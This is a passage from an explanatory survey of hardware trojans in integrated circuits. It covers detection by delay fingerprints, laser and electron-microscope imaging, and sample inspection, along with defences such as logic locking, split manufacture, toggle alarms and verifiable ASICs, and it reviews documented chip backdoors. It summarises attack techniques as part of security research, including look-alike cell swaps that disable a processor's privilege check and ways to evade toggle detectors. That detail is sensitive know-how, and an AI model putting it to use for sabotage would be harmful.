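All these comparisons need a golden chip, one that testers know to be clean. *LASCA*, a study of delay measurements, explains that having a trusted foundry make a few golden chips usually costs too much, and that foundries' processes differ too much for one foundry's golden chip to serve as the reference for another's chips. It replaces the golden chip with a model that starts from the delays predicted by design software and uses machine learning to correct them.

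In Agrawal's procedure, the golden chips come from the suspect foundry, and inspectors dismantle them to check that they are clean. If the foundry put a trojan in every chip, the inspectors either find it, which makes the fingerprint unnecessary, or miss it, and it becomes part of the fingerprint. The method is therefore useful mainly when only some of the chips contain a trojan.

Testers can also compare a chip with itself by applying the same inputs at two different times and measuring the current each time. This removes the effect of variation between chips. It can reveal a trojan whose internal state has changed between the two measurements, such as a counter that has advanced, but it misses a trojan that draws the same current both times.

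### Delay fingerprints

Jin and Makris measured delays because they considered total power too coarse a measure for a large chip. A trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip may still add noticeably to the delay of one signal.

They tested the idea in simulation on a circuit for DES, an older encryption method, with the equivalent of 3,147 simple gates. They generated 990 clean chips and varied the gate delays at random by up to 7.5% in either direction. They applied 163 input patterns to each chip and recorded the delay at each of its 64 outputs for every pattern, which gave 10,432 delays per chip.

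For each output, software reduced the 163 delays to three numbers, the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. It then drew the smallest shape without dents that enclosed the points of all 990 clean chips. A suspect chip passed only if, for each of the 64 outputs, its point lay inside or close to that output's shape.

Jin and Makris then simulated 800 chips, 200 for each of four trojans. Three of the trojans compared two signals and could alter one of them. Each took up 0.13% of the circuit, yet the method detected every chip that contained one. The fourth trojan, a 4-bit counter, was about six times as large, but the method detected only 36% of the chips that contained it.

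The difference comes from how each trojan connects to the circuit. The comparators insert an extra gate into a signal's path, so the signal takes longer to arrive. The counter only taps a wire, which slows the signal slightly. A trojan that leaks a key by radio can also work by only tapping wires. A2's trigger taps a wire too, and slows the signal on it by 1.2 picoseconds.

The experiment doesn't give a reliable false-alarm rate, because Jin and Makris drew the shapes around data from the 990 clean chips and didn't test any other clean chips. A new clean chip has 64 chances to fall outside a shape, so false alarms could be common.

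Measuring so many delays on real chips is also harder than simulating them. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a method by Li and Lach that places a second register at the end of a signal's path and runs it on a slightly shifted clock. Testers change the shift in small steps until the two registers disagree, which shows when the signal arrived. The chip also needs a temperature sensor, because temperature affects the delays. A modern design has millions of paths, so the extra registers would take up a lot of room.

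### Reading dormant transistors with a laser

Power and delay measurements combine the effects of many transistors, but testers can examine a much smaller area at a time with a laser. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so they can shine the laser into the back of a chip and measure the reflection, which depends on the electric charge in the transistors under the beam.

An older version of this technique detects only parts of a circuit that are switching at a known frequency. In 2014, Intel engineers introduced laser logic state imaging, which can read a circuit that isn't switching. Testers stop the clock and make the supply voltage rise and fall slightly, about 80,000 times a second. In a transistor that is on, the charge varies with the voltage, and so does the reflected laser light. *Chypnosis* (2025) explains that a transistor that is off gives no significant signal. Scanning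 the laser across the chip therefore produces a map of which transistors are on. A dormant trojan's transistors are also on or off, so the trojan should appear on the map.

Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik tried this on three FPGAs in *Trojan Awakener* (2021), two made in 28-nanometre processes and one in a 20-nanometre process. A customer's circuit on an FPGA consists of settings in ready-made blocks, so an attacker can add a trojan after manufacture without changing anything visible in an ordinary photograph. The researchers imaged the clean design and the altered one with the clock stopped at the same tick, then subtracted one image from the other.

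The images revealed small changes to a single block's settings and to a signal's route. Krachenfels and colleagues also tried two trojans from Trust-Hub on one of the 28-nanometre FPGAs. One added six gates, and the other included a counter with 15 states. Both produced clear differences in the images, while two images of the same clean design showed no clear differences.

They conclude that no malicious change to an FPGA's settings goes undetected. That claim is too broad to rest on two trojans and a few small test circuits, especially without reported error rates. The size of the difference also seemed to depend on how many internal switches changed state because of the new settings, and didn't depend simply on how many settings had changed. The number of switches varied with the inputs, so an attacker might find a change that barely shows at the clock tick the tester chooses.

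The FPGA experiments avoided manufacturing variation by comparing different settings on the same device. If a customer suspects the foundry, however, they have no earlier image of a clean chip to compare against. Krachenfels and colleagues suggest instead locating the transistors and comparing them with the layout. They expect this would reveal A2's capacitor and the altered doping in Becker's trojans, since both affect the reflected light, but they tested neither. Changes to only the metal wiring might not show.

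Resolution is a limitation too. The smallest spot that a lens can focus light into is roughly

d = λ / (2 · NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With λ = 1.3 micrometres and NA = 0.71, d is about 0.9 micrometres, far larger than a modern transistor. The method still works because the laser moves in steps of a few nanometres, so each transistor affects many overlapping measurements. A special lens can reduce the resolution limit to 0.25 micrometres, which Krachenfels and colleagues consider enough to tell transistors apart in a 14-nanometre process.

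The scan doesn't destroy the chip, so testers can in principle check the very device that will go into a product. But they have to make the supply voltage fluctuate, and circuit boards contain capacitors to prevent that, so the researchers removed the larger ones from all three boards. They also had to chill one FPGA in a household freezer and prise off its lid with a knife. Scanning is also slow. At 3.3 milliseconds per pixel, one of their typical settings, a million-pixel image takes 55 minutes, and a whole chip needs many images.

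More recent work treats the technique as a way to attack chips. *Chypnosis* discusses using it to read secrets from a chip whose clock has stopped. A package that gives inspectors easy access to the silicon also gives it to attackers.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

An electron microscope can show much finer detail than infrared imaging. Puschner, Kison and colleagues used one to compare four real chips with their layouts (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023). One team made small changes, and the other had to find them.

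The chips already existed, so the first team changed the layout files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch as a foundry altering a chip. The team made ten changes at random positions for each chip. Four looked like added logic cells and six like one cell swapped for another. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says the searchers didn't know exactly what to look for or where.

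The searchers milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the transistors and their contacts. They took several thousand images, which software joined together, aligned with the layout and cut into individual cells. To find added logic, the software looked for vias where the layout showed only filler cells, which contain no logic. Vias are the small vertical connections between a chip's layers, and they appear as bright dots in the images. To find swapped cells, the software compared each cell with a reference image of the type specified in the layout.

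| Process | Cells in the chip | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | **3 of 6** | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 6,600. Dust or debris obscured 161 cells and caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum reports 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells and doesn't explain why its cell total differs.

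The searchers found all 16 added cells, even in the most advanced process, so a foundry that fills empty space with a digital trigger runs a serious risk of discovery. A2 might be visible too, since its trigger is about the size of a gate. But the searchers examined only the lowest layer, and most of a chip's wiring is in the metal layers above it. An attacker who only rerouted those wires could escape this inspection.

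The four chips were also small. The examined area of the 28-nanometre chip was 0.96 square millimetres. At the same rate, examining a 100-square-millimetre chip would take one microscope about five months and produce roughly 37,000 false alarms for people to review. A microscope designed for photographing chips, used in a clean room, should do better, but better pictures may not have caught the three missed swaps.

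### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether the misses came from poor image quality or from the cells themselves. The 2023 changes were random, but a real attacker could choose two cells that look alike but do different things.

To reduce the effect of dirt and noise, they lined up 50 examples of each type of cell and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width and different functions, and gave each pair a similarity score:

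S = m / (m + u)

Here m is the number of vias that line up, and u is the number that appear in only one of the two cells. In the researchers' example of two OR gates, 12 vias line up and four don't, so S = 12/16 = 0.75. At S = 1, the cells can't be told apart by their vias.

| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with S = 1 | Functions of those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
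| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | none (the closest pair scores 0.97) |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | four pairs of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

In every pair of cells that look identical, one outputs the opposite of the other. For example, the inverter looks the same as the buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The cells must therefore differ somewhere, but the pictures from the back don't show where. Dorschel and colleagues expect that photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would add little for these pairs. Imaging that reveals doping could distinguish some of them, but they consider it too expensive for a whole chip.

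However, the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs appear only 9,631 times in the 28-nanometre chip. That is less than 1% of its cells, so inspectors could in principle reserve the expensive imaging for those.

The vias also helped to find ordinary swaps. With the new method, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 swapped cells from the 2023 experiment, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms for swapped cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. (The paper's text says that false alarms fell in three of the four processes, but its table shows a fall in only two.)

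Both explanations for the misses were partly right. Better image analysis caught the random swaps, but it can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in more advanced processes because their cells are more regular. That is plausible, but they had only one cell library for each process and no process newer than 28 nanometres.

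### A processor without a privilege check

To show what such a swap could do, Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor core, in both the 65- and 28-nanometre processes. Swapping three XNOR gates for XOR gates in the 65-nanometre version, or two inverters for buffers in the 28-nanometre version, made the processor's privilege check always succeed. Any program could then read protected memory or change settings reserved for the operating system. The swaps needed no new wires because the old and new cells had identical connections.

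The researchers checked the layouts in simulation and didn't have the altered chips made. They could judge what an inspector would see because the 2023 images already showed nearly all the cells. The 28-nanometre version is better hidden, as the 65-nanometre library contains no identical pair of cells. For the ten most similar 65-nanometre pairs, the software missed at most about half of the swapped cells. At that rate, it would miss all three swaps only one time in eight if the misses were independent. The inspector would still have to pick the real swaps out of thousands of false alarms.

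This trojan is easy to find by other means because it has no trigger. A tester can run a program that tries to exceed its privileges and see whether the processor stops it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that such an attempt would make the trojan obvious. Ordinary factory tests might also catch it, since a check that always succeeds behaves like a stuck-at fault. Dorschel and colleagues say that a version with a trigger would need significantly more swaps and more sophistication. Attackers limited to swaps can't add gates or wires, so they would have to build the trigger from circuits already in the design.

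To fix this, designers can tell their software not to use any cell from an identical pair. An attacker can still put one of the banned cells into the chip, but it will no longer match the cell it replaces. When Dorschel and colleagues banned all nine types from the 28-nanometre processor, its area grew by only 0.013%, its power by 0.022% and its delay by 0.047%. They also want foundries to design future libraries so that no two cells have the same pattern of vias.

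This remedy works against an attacker who swaps cells from the foundry's library. Dorschel and colleagues deliberately left out attackers who alter the manufacturing process, for example by changing the doping.

### Inspecting a sample

Preparing a chip for the electron microscope destroys it, so the customer can inspect only a sample and has to assume that the other chips are the same. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar warn that this assumption fails if the attacker put the trojan in only some of the chips.

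If a share f of the chips contains a trojan and the customer picks n at random from a large batch, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows how many chips the customer must destroy for P to reach 95%, and how long imaging them would take at 36 hours per chip, the time needed for the 28-nanometre chip.

| Share of chips with a trojan | Chips to destroy | Time on one microscope |
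|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12 years |

These figures assume that the inspection never misses a trojan. Sampling is practically useless if an attacker alters a single chip for one victim, and it can't protect against someone who swaps chips after the inspection.

Sampling works much better against a foundry that alters the whole production run. Foundries print circuits using masks, which act like stencils, so a change to a mask is printed every time the foundry uses it. If every chip contains the trojan, carefully inspecting one may be enough to find it. To alter only some of the chips, the foundry needs an additional mask, or a mask that carries several copies of the chip, only some of them changed.

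Fingerprints can extend the result from the sample to the other chips, as Agrawal and colleagues intended. Inspectors confirm that the dismantled chips are clean, and testers then compare every remaining chip's fingerprint with theirs. This could catch a large trojan in a few of the remaining chips. A swap of two or three cells among more than a million would probably be too small to distinguish from manufacturing variation.

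### X-rays and infrared light

X-ray tomography comes closest to an ideal inspection, which would show every detail of a chip and leave it working. It combines X-ray pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image, without removing any of the chip's layers. According to Dorschel and colleagues, though, imaging chips in enough detail has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Few customers could send every chip they buy to one.

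Infrared inspection needs far less equipment, and a customer could use it on every chip whose silicon is accessible from the back. But it has the same resolution problem as the laser and can't read the state of each transistor as the laser can, so it shows only blurred outlines of the circuit. It might reveal that a chip is the wrong model or that a large block is missing, but it can't show whether a cell contains an XOR or an XNOR gate.

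Designers could make infrared inspection more useful by modifying the chip's cells. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to put tiny metal structures in the cells so that each type reflects infrared light differently, or to add optical features to the filler cells so that replacing one changes the image. Designers would have to make these changes before manufacture, so they can't help a customer who buys finished chips from a catalogue.

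### How much of this research can others repeat?

Reverse engineering a whole chip means checking its wiring as well as its lowest layer. Inspectors have to photograph each layer, remove it to reach the next, and then reconstruct the netlist. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on recovering and analysing netlists. It concludes that fully automatic recognition remains unrealistic, and that perfect results require several samples of the same chip because a mistake in removing a layer can't be undone.

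The research also lags behind the industry. Of 40 imaging papers that state which process they examined, only four cover processes of 22 nanometres or below, and none covers the newest kind of transistor, which manufacturers introduced around 2022. Another 39 papers don't state the process.

Karadağ and colleagues then tried to repeat the published results. Only 30 of the 187 papers had released materials such as software or images, and they could reproduce the key results for seven, which is 4% of all the papers and 23% of those with materials. Two research assistants worked on this for more than six months and spent at least six hours on a set of materials before giving up on it.

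The low figure doesn't mean the other results are wrong. Every tool that was still available ran, and the failures occurred because the data, the correct answers or the scoring software was missing. Karadağ and colleagues also left out papers mainly about trojans, so the 4% doesn't measure how reliable trojan detection is. But anyone checking a chip's wiring for trojans depends on the same methods, and for most of them has to trust the original researchers' reported results.

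Legal restrictions are part of the reason. Companies treat their layouts and cell libraries as trade secrets, so researchers often can't publish pictures of the chips they have examined. Karadağ and colleagues suggest photographing chips with open-source designs, made in processes whose details are also public. Puschner and colleagues instead anonymised the layouts in their images and released them. Dorschel and colleagues used those images to find the look-alike cells without preparing any chips themselves.

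## Can a system be safe if its chips cannot be certified?

Even careful inspection of a sample leaves some doubt about the rest of the chips, so several defences work without establishing that a chip is clean. Some make a trojan harder to insert, and others raise an alarm when one takes effect or check the chip's outputs. All of them require the owner to trust something, such as a secret key, a second factory or a smaller chip.

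### Filling the empty space

A foundry needs space in the layout to add a trojan, so designers can pack the layout tightly and put filler cells in the remaining gaps. But ordinary filler cells play no part in the chip's logic, so an attacker can remove them and use the space. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds this weakness in most earlier methods. An attacker can also use standard editing software to move cells and join small gaps into a larger one.

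Some designers fill the gaps in a chip's layout with self-test circuits, so that a test fails if an attacker removes them. This works fully only if the tests cover all the added logic, which is hard in a large design. Even very dense layouts leave some room, and the A2 trojan needs only about 20 placement sites, the small slots into which layout software puts cells.

### Locking the circuit with a key

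Logic locking adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key, which the owner loads into the chip after manufacture. If a design needs an AND gate, the locked version produces both the AND result and its opposite, and a key bit selects one. The foundry can see both but doesn't know which one the owner will select. Similarly, an attacker who wants to read a locked register can't tell whether each bit will arrive as stored or inverted.

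TroLLoc first locks the registers that hold sensitive data, then fills most of the remaining space with more locking gates and the memory elements for their key bits. The chip needs these gates to work, so an attacker can't simply delete them.

Wang and colleagues tried two versions on 12 benchmark designs. Both removed about 90% of the free sites on average and increased power consumption by about 18%. Some signals arrived up to 3.1% of a clock period late, so the owner would have to run those chips slightly slower.

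Wang and colleagues then tried to insert nine digital trojans into the protected layouts. The better version made insertion harder in eight cases and impractical in six, but an attacker could still insert the other three trojans with manageable effort. The experiment didn't include A2. Every protected layout had at least 185 free sites, although these may be too scattered to use. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't modify transistors, so their results don't apply to doping changes.

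Locking fails if the attacker can work out the key. When a machine-learning attack guessed key bits in an older locking scheme, about 69–98% of its guesses were correct. Against TroLLoc, 45–53% were correct on most designs, about the same as random guessing. The attack reached 67% and 70% on two small designs, but it made only six guesses on one and 40 on the other.

The owner must still trust the designers and whoever holds the key. The foundry must also not have an unlocked chip, because other attacks recover keys by comparing a working chip with the locked netlist. It is safe to assume the foundry has none for the first production run, but it could buy the finished product before a second run.

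### Splitting manufacture between two factories

In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the rest of the wiring. Staff at the untrusted foundry can see many gates but few of the connections between them, so they would struggle to tell which register controls a processor's privileges.

Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, used split manufacturing for a 65-nanometre data-compression chip with circuits that check for trojans. If one factory makes the whole chip, those circuits need programmable switches to hide how they work. In one configuration, leaving out the switches reduced the extra chip area from 34% to 32%. That small saving doesn't account for the cost of using a second factory.

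Even with the wires hidden, the gates' positions give the first foundry clues about the missing connections, because layout software places connected gates near one another to keep wires short. The first foundry can also make transistors age faster without knowing what they do. The owner has to trust the second foundry, which must be able to make wiring fine enough to connect to the advanced transistors underneath.

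### An alarm for rapid toggling

*On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) describes R2D2, a guard circuit that detects the rapid toggling that activates the A2 trojan. R2D2 divides time into short windows and interrupts the processor if a guarded wire toggles a threshold number of times within one window.

The count restarts with each window, so a burst of toggles may fall half in one window and half in the next. To be sure of detecting a trojan that needs n toggles, the designer must therefore choose

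A ≤ n / 2

The threshold must also exceed the wire's normal count, or false alarms will be common. If n is between A and 2A, Hou and colleagues put the detection rate at n/A − 1. They calculated these rates rather than measuring them on a set of trojans.

An Arm-compatible processor made in a 130-nanometre process contained both the R2D2 guard and a trojan based on A2. R2D2 watched one signal and took up 0.0037% of the chip. On the finished chip, the trojan changed a register as intended, and R2D2 raised its alarm when the test program toggled the watched signal. In simulation, R2D2 raised the alarm before the trojan could act.

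This trojan needed 180 toggles to activate, compared with 7 to 14 for the original A2. Hou and colleagues set the threshold at 64, which is too high to catch the original. To be sure of catching a seven-toggle trigger, they would have to lower it to three. That would cause more false alarms, but each one only pauses the processor while software checks whether its privileges have changed.

The speed of the toggling also matters. In the simulation, a window lasted 256 clock ticks, or 1.7 microseconds, and the attack toggled its wire 20 million times a second, which is only 34 complete toggles per window. The guard could therefore reach 64 only by counting each rise and fall separately. A slightly slower attack might go unnoticed if it still activated the trojan.

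Designers can cover more wires with little extra circuitry by XORing several quiet signals together and counting changes in the result. But an attacker who knows the grouping can toggle two wires in the same group at once so that their changes cancel out. Hou and colleagues suggest choosing the guarded wires after manufacture, when the foundry can no longer adapt the trojan. A foundry could also disconnect the alarm, so testers should trigger it to check that it works.

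The owner still has to trust the designer's choice of wires and the software that responds to the alarm. R2D2 also misses triggers like DELTA.

### Checking encoded outputs

TPAD checks for wrong values, whatever kind of trigger caused them. One added circuit predicts a property of the correct output, and another calculates the same property from the actual output. If the two results differ, the chip reports an error.

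Parity is a simple property that records whether the number of ones is odd or even. Suppose one parity check covers output bits 1 and 2, and another covers bits 3 and 4. An attacker who knows this can flip bits 1 and 2 together without changing either check. TPAD therefore chooses at random which bits each check covers and uses programmable switches to hide the choice from the foundry. With r checks, an error that flips many bits has about a 2^−r chance of going undetected.

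Wu and colleagues simulated this on an OpenRISC processor:

| Parity checks per stage | Errors detected | Extra area | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 114% | 34% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 131% | 43% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 157% | 60% |

Even the weakest protection more than doubles the processor's area. If a trojan always flips the same bits and escapes detection once, it will escape every time as long as the groups stay the same.

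Some circuits can be checked with less hardware. For the data compressor, TPAD decompresses the result and compares it with the original. The test chip detected 99.998% of simulated logic attacks, and those it missed only made the compression less effective. These checks typically add around 30% to the compressor's area. For a circuit that computes Fourier transforms, the checks added 7.4% to the area and caught 99% of logic attacks in simulation. The paper's abstract gives the 99.998% and 7.4% figures together, but they come from different designs.

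An attacker could also try to silence the alarm. If a constant 0 meant "no error", a trojan could hold the alarm wire at 0. TPAD's alarm signal instead follows a secret changing sequence, and a separate monitor chip checks that the sequence is correct.

The switch settings have to stay secret too. Wu and colleagues say TPAD can prevent 99.98% of attacks that rely on detailed knowledge of the design. This figure assumes the attacker must guess 80 switch settings and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. If the chance per switch is 95%, the attack succeeds 1.65% of the time.

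TPAD requires the owner to trust the RTL, the monitor chip and the people who assemble the system. The monitor chip could come from an older, trusted foundry. If the RTL contains a trojan, the prediction circuit will predict the trojan's output, so TPAD won't detect it. TPAD also doesn't detect secrets leaking through radio signals or power consumption.

### A slow chip that verifies a fast one

Checking an answer can be much less work than computing it. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) uses this to pair a fast chip from an untrusted foundry with a slow chip from a trusted one. The fast chip computes each answer and proves to the slow chip that the answer is correct. The paper's system, Zebra, handles computations made of layers of additions and multiplications, and works with remainders after division by a large prime.

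The main step lets the slow chip check a long sum without adding it up. As a small illustration, take the formula g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab. Each of a and b can be 0 or 1, and the fast chip reports that the four possible values of g add up to 11. The check then goes as follows:

1. The fast chip adds the cases b = 0 and b = 1 together and sends the resulting formula, 2 + 7a. The slow chip tries a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as reported.
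2. The slow chip picks a random value for a, say 5. The formula gives 37.
3. The fast chip sends the formula for g when a is 5, which is 11 + 15b. The slow chip tries b = 0 and b = 1 and gets 11 + 26 = 37, which matches.
4. The slow chip picks a random value for b, say 4. The new formula gives 71. The slow chip works out g(5, 4) for itself and also gets 71, so it accepts the sum.

Now suppose the fast chip reports 12. Its first formula must then be wrong. It could be 2 + 8a, for example, which equals 2 at a = 0 and 10 at a = 1, for a total of 12. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random point. At a = 5 it gives 42 instead of 37. The values of the next formula must then add up to 42, so that formula is also wrong. The slow chip's own calculation at the end almost certainly exposes the error.

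This saves no work with four values, but the number of rounds grows far more slowly than the length of the sum. Zebra needs only 28 rounds for a layer of 16,384 operations. It writes the results of each layer as a sum that depends on the layer before, so the two chips can work backwards from the answer to the input, which the slow chip already has. The chance that a wrong answer passes is less than

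ε = (⌈log₂|y|⌉ + 5 · d · log₂G) / p

Here |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers and G the number of operations in each layer. With 20 layers, 16,384 operations per layer, 16,384 outputs and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance is about 6 in 10¹⁶. This holds however the foundry altered the fast chip, whether with a 128-bit trigger, a capacitor or a change in doping, because the slow chip checks the answer without using any information about the circuit that produced it.

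Wahby and colleagues designed and simulated Zebra with a 350-nanometre verifier and a 7-nanometre fast chip, but did not have the chips made. They compared it with a 350-nanometre chip that does the whole computation itself. For a relative of the Fourier transform, Zebra roughly matched that chip at 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger transforms. It needs a technology gap of more than a decade between the verifier and the fast chip, and a computation with tens of thousands of operations. Even then, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than the fast chip would without verification. It is poorly suited to ordinary software, which is full of comparisons and memory lookups.

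Those figures also leave out the work of preparing secret data for the slow chip's questions. At 10,000 computations a second, Zebra would use up a 10-terabyte drive of this data in about a day. In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), Wahby, Ji and colleagues called their earlier assumption of daily drive deliveries "preposterous". The figures for their next system, Giraffe, include the preparation. Giraffe breaks even when it runs about 30 copies of the same computation on different inputs, but its absolute resource use is still very high.

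Neither system guarantees secrecy. The fast chip needs the input to compute the answer, so it could leak the input by radio while still returning a correct answer and proof. Wahby and colleagues therefore require that the fast chip connect only to the slow one, and say that the two may need separate power supplies and shielding. The fast chip could also be designed to leak information by failing at chosen moments, so the owner must discard any secret data used in a failed check.

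Using a slow trusted chip to check a fast untrusted one does not guarantee availability either. If the fast chip stops working, the slow chip can reject its output or shut it down, but the owner still has no answer. Trusted hardware could compute the answer as a backup, but it would be slow, which is why the fast chip was needed.

### Comparing chips from different makers

A simpler approach is to have two foundries make the chip, give both versions the same inputs and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, a trusted processor can raise an alarm or put the system into a safe state. This works for any computation with a definite answer, and requires roughly one extra chip plus the comparison. With chips from three foundries, the system can take the majority answer and keep running.

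The comparison cannot detect an error if both chips give the same wrong answer. Wahby and colleagues consider collusion between foundries a real possibility because there are so few of them. In 2016 they counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries, and had heard that only four would be able to manufacture at 14 nanometres or below. The foundries don't have to collude if both receive the same sabotaged RTL. An owner can reduce that risk by using separate design teams, but those teams may still buy a block from the same supplier.

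Independently designed chips can also legitimately produce different outputs wherever the specification allows any value. Engineers must either set the comparator to ignore those outputs, which a trojan could then alter undetected, or specify them fully. Comparison can't test a random-number generator, since two good generators should give different numbers. It also makes a secret key harder to protect, because a second chip holds the key and either one could leak it.

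### The checker is also a chip

All these defences depend on hardware that could itself contain a trojan. A compromised comparator could report a match when there is none, and Zebra's slow chip or TPAD's monitor could similarly accept wrong results. Any chip added to check these components could also contain a trojan. In Zebra, the computers that prepare the secret data must be trustworthy too.

The usual reply is that the last checker can be small, simple and made with an older process. This greatly reduces the remaining doubt, although it doesn't end the regress in principle. A complete formal proof is more realistic for a comparator than for a modern processor. Older chips are also easier to inspect because their features are larger. Infrared lenses might even resolve the features of a 350-nanometre checker, so inspectors could scan every chip without destroying it.

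For the largest transform, the computing circuits on Zebra's slow chip take up a sizeable 51 square millimetres. However, about 16 copies of the same multiplier fill most of that area, so inspectors would be looking at a repetitive design. The owner can also use one verifier design for many different computations, which spreads the effort of a careful proof and inspection.

Wahby and colleagues trust the older foundry rather than inspecting its chips. They also suggest using an existing processor that the owner assumes was made before trojans became a concern. This is cheap, but the owner has to guess when the first attackers started.

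### Official levels of assurance

The US government grades the precautions taken against trojans in military chips, but doesn't require proof that every chip is trojan-free. The National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sets out three levels of hardware assurance for custom chips and FPGAs. The guidance's introductory report, *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), presents these levels as a consistent and measurable way to deal with manufacturing risks.

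According to the NSA summary in Schneier on Security's *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a component's assurance level depends on how badly the nation would suffer if the whole system failed or an attacker subverted it, and on how critical the component is to that system. The level therefore measures the potential harm rather than the probability that the chip is clean.

The NSA published detailed guidance for FPGAs first. It issued its Level 3 report, *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), in June 2023 and updated its Level 1 report, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), in May 2024. According to HSToday's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DoD Microelectronics from Adversary Influence*, the Level 1 report gives countermeasures for each relevant category of threat. A companion document describes how engineers should check purchased designs for trojans.

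Guidance for ASICs, chips designed for one job, is newer. Rambus, a company that sells chip-security technology, reports that the NSA released a catalogue of threats to ASICs and a Level 1 guide on 25 August 2026. The guide is the first of three planned reports, one for each level. It covers deliberate threats during design and manufacture, and supplements the military's existing requirements for trusted suppliers.

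## Has a hardware trojan ever been found in a chip on the market?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a chip factory inserted a trojan into a commercial product. Researchers have found hidden access in several chips on the market, but the chips' own designers probably put it there. Thieves have also sold devices containing malicious hardware, which they added after the original chips had left the factory.

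| Case | Best description | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 FPGAs, 2012 | Factory debugging access | Researchers tried undocumented commands |
| VIA C3 processors, 2018 | Debugging feature left switched on in some machines | A researcher tested undocumented instructions |
| Supermicro server boards, 2018 | Unproven allegation | Mostly unnamed sources spoke to the press |
| FM11RF08S access cards, 2024 | Undocumented feature, purpose unknown | A researcher sent the card unusual commands |
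| Nvidia H20 AI chips, 2025 | Unproven allegation | A regulator summoned the company |
| Ledger and Trezor wallets, 2026 | Confirmed malicious hardware, added after manufacture | People opened the devices |

### A hidden key in a military-grade FPGA

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA from the American company Actel, which Microsemi later bought. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods reported in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* that the ProASIC3 had a backdoor giving access to its configuration, the circuit a customer has loaded into it. The backdoor was in the silicon, not in any firmware. To their knowledge, it was the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip.

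The researchers found it through JTAG, the standard test port. According to Skorobogatov's slides, they scanned the port's commands, measured the length of the register behind each one and checked whether they could change its contents. Files from the chip's design software contained further hints about unused parts of the command space. The hidden functions needed a key, and the slides give an estimate of hundreds of years for a standard power attack on a key with similar protection. The researchers extracted this key with their own, more sensitive measuring technique.

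An early draft leaked in May 2012 and set off rumours that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors into chips, according to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. The draft said the chip was made in China, but the passage quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) attributed the backdoor to "the manufacturer". Microsemi replied that it had designed no feature for getting around a customer's security. It said the key would at most open an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis, which it disabled in shipped devices. Skorobogatov and Woods published a response dated the same day.

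Microsemi's explanation of the circuit's purpose is plausible, and no published evidence suggests that a foundry sabotaged the chip. The circuit is therefore best described as debugging access, though someone could still use it to copy a customer's design.

Ordinary verification would not have flagged the test facility if it was already in the company's own RTL. Customers normally test only the documented commands. They could have scanned for undocumented ones fairly easily, but without the key they would have learned only that such commands existed.

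In 2018 Christopher Domas (xoreaxeaxeax) announced "hardware backdoors in some x86 CPUs" in *rosenbridge*. Some machines with VIA C3 processors had a second instruction set left enabled, so an ordinary program could switch to it and take over the operating system. But VIA's data sheet had already mentioned this instruction set as a feature for testing and debugging, without giving details.

### One key for every access card

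MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that many offices and hotels use to open doors. In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, the leading Chinese maker of unlicensed compatible chips, released the FM11RF08S, which was protected against all known attacks that need only the card. *MIFARE Classic*, by Teuwen of the security company Quarkslab, describes several attacks that defeat this protection. Quarkslab announced in 2024 that the research had also uncovered a hardware backdoor.

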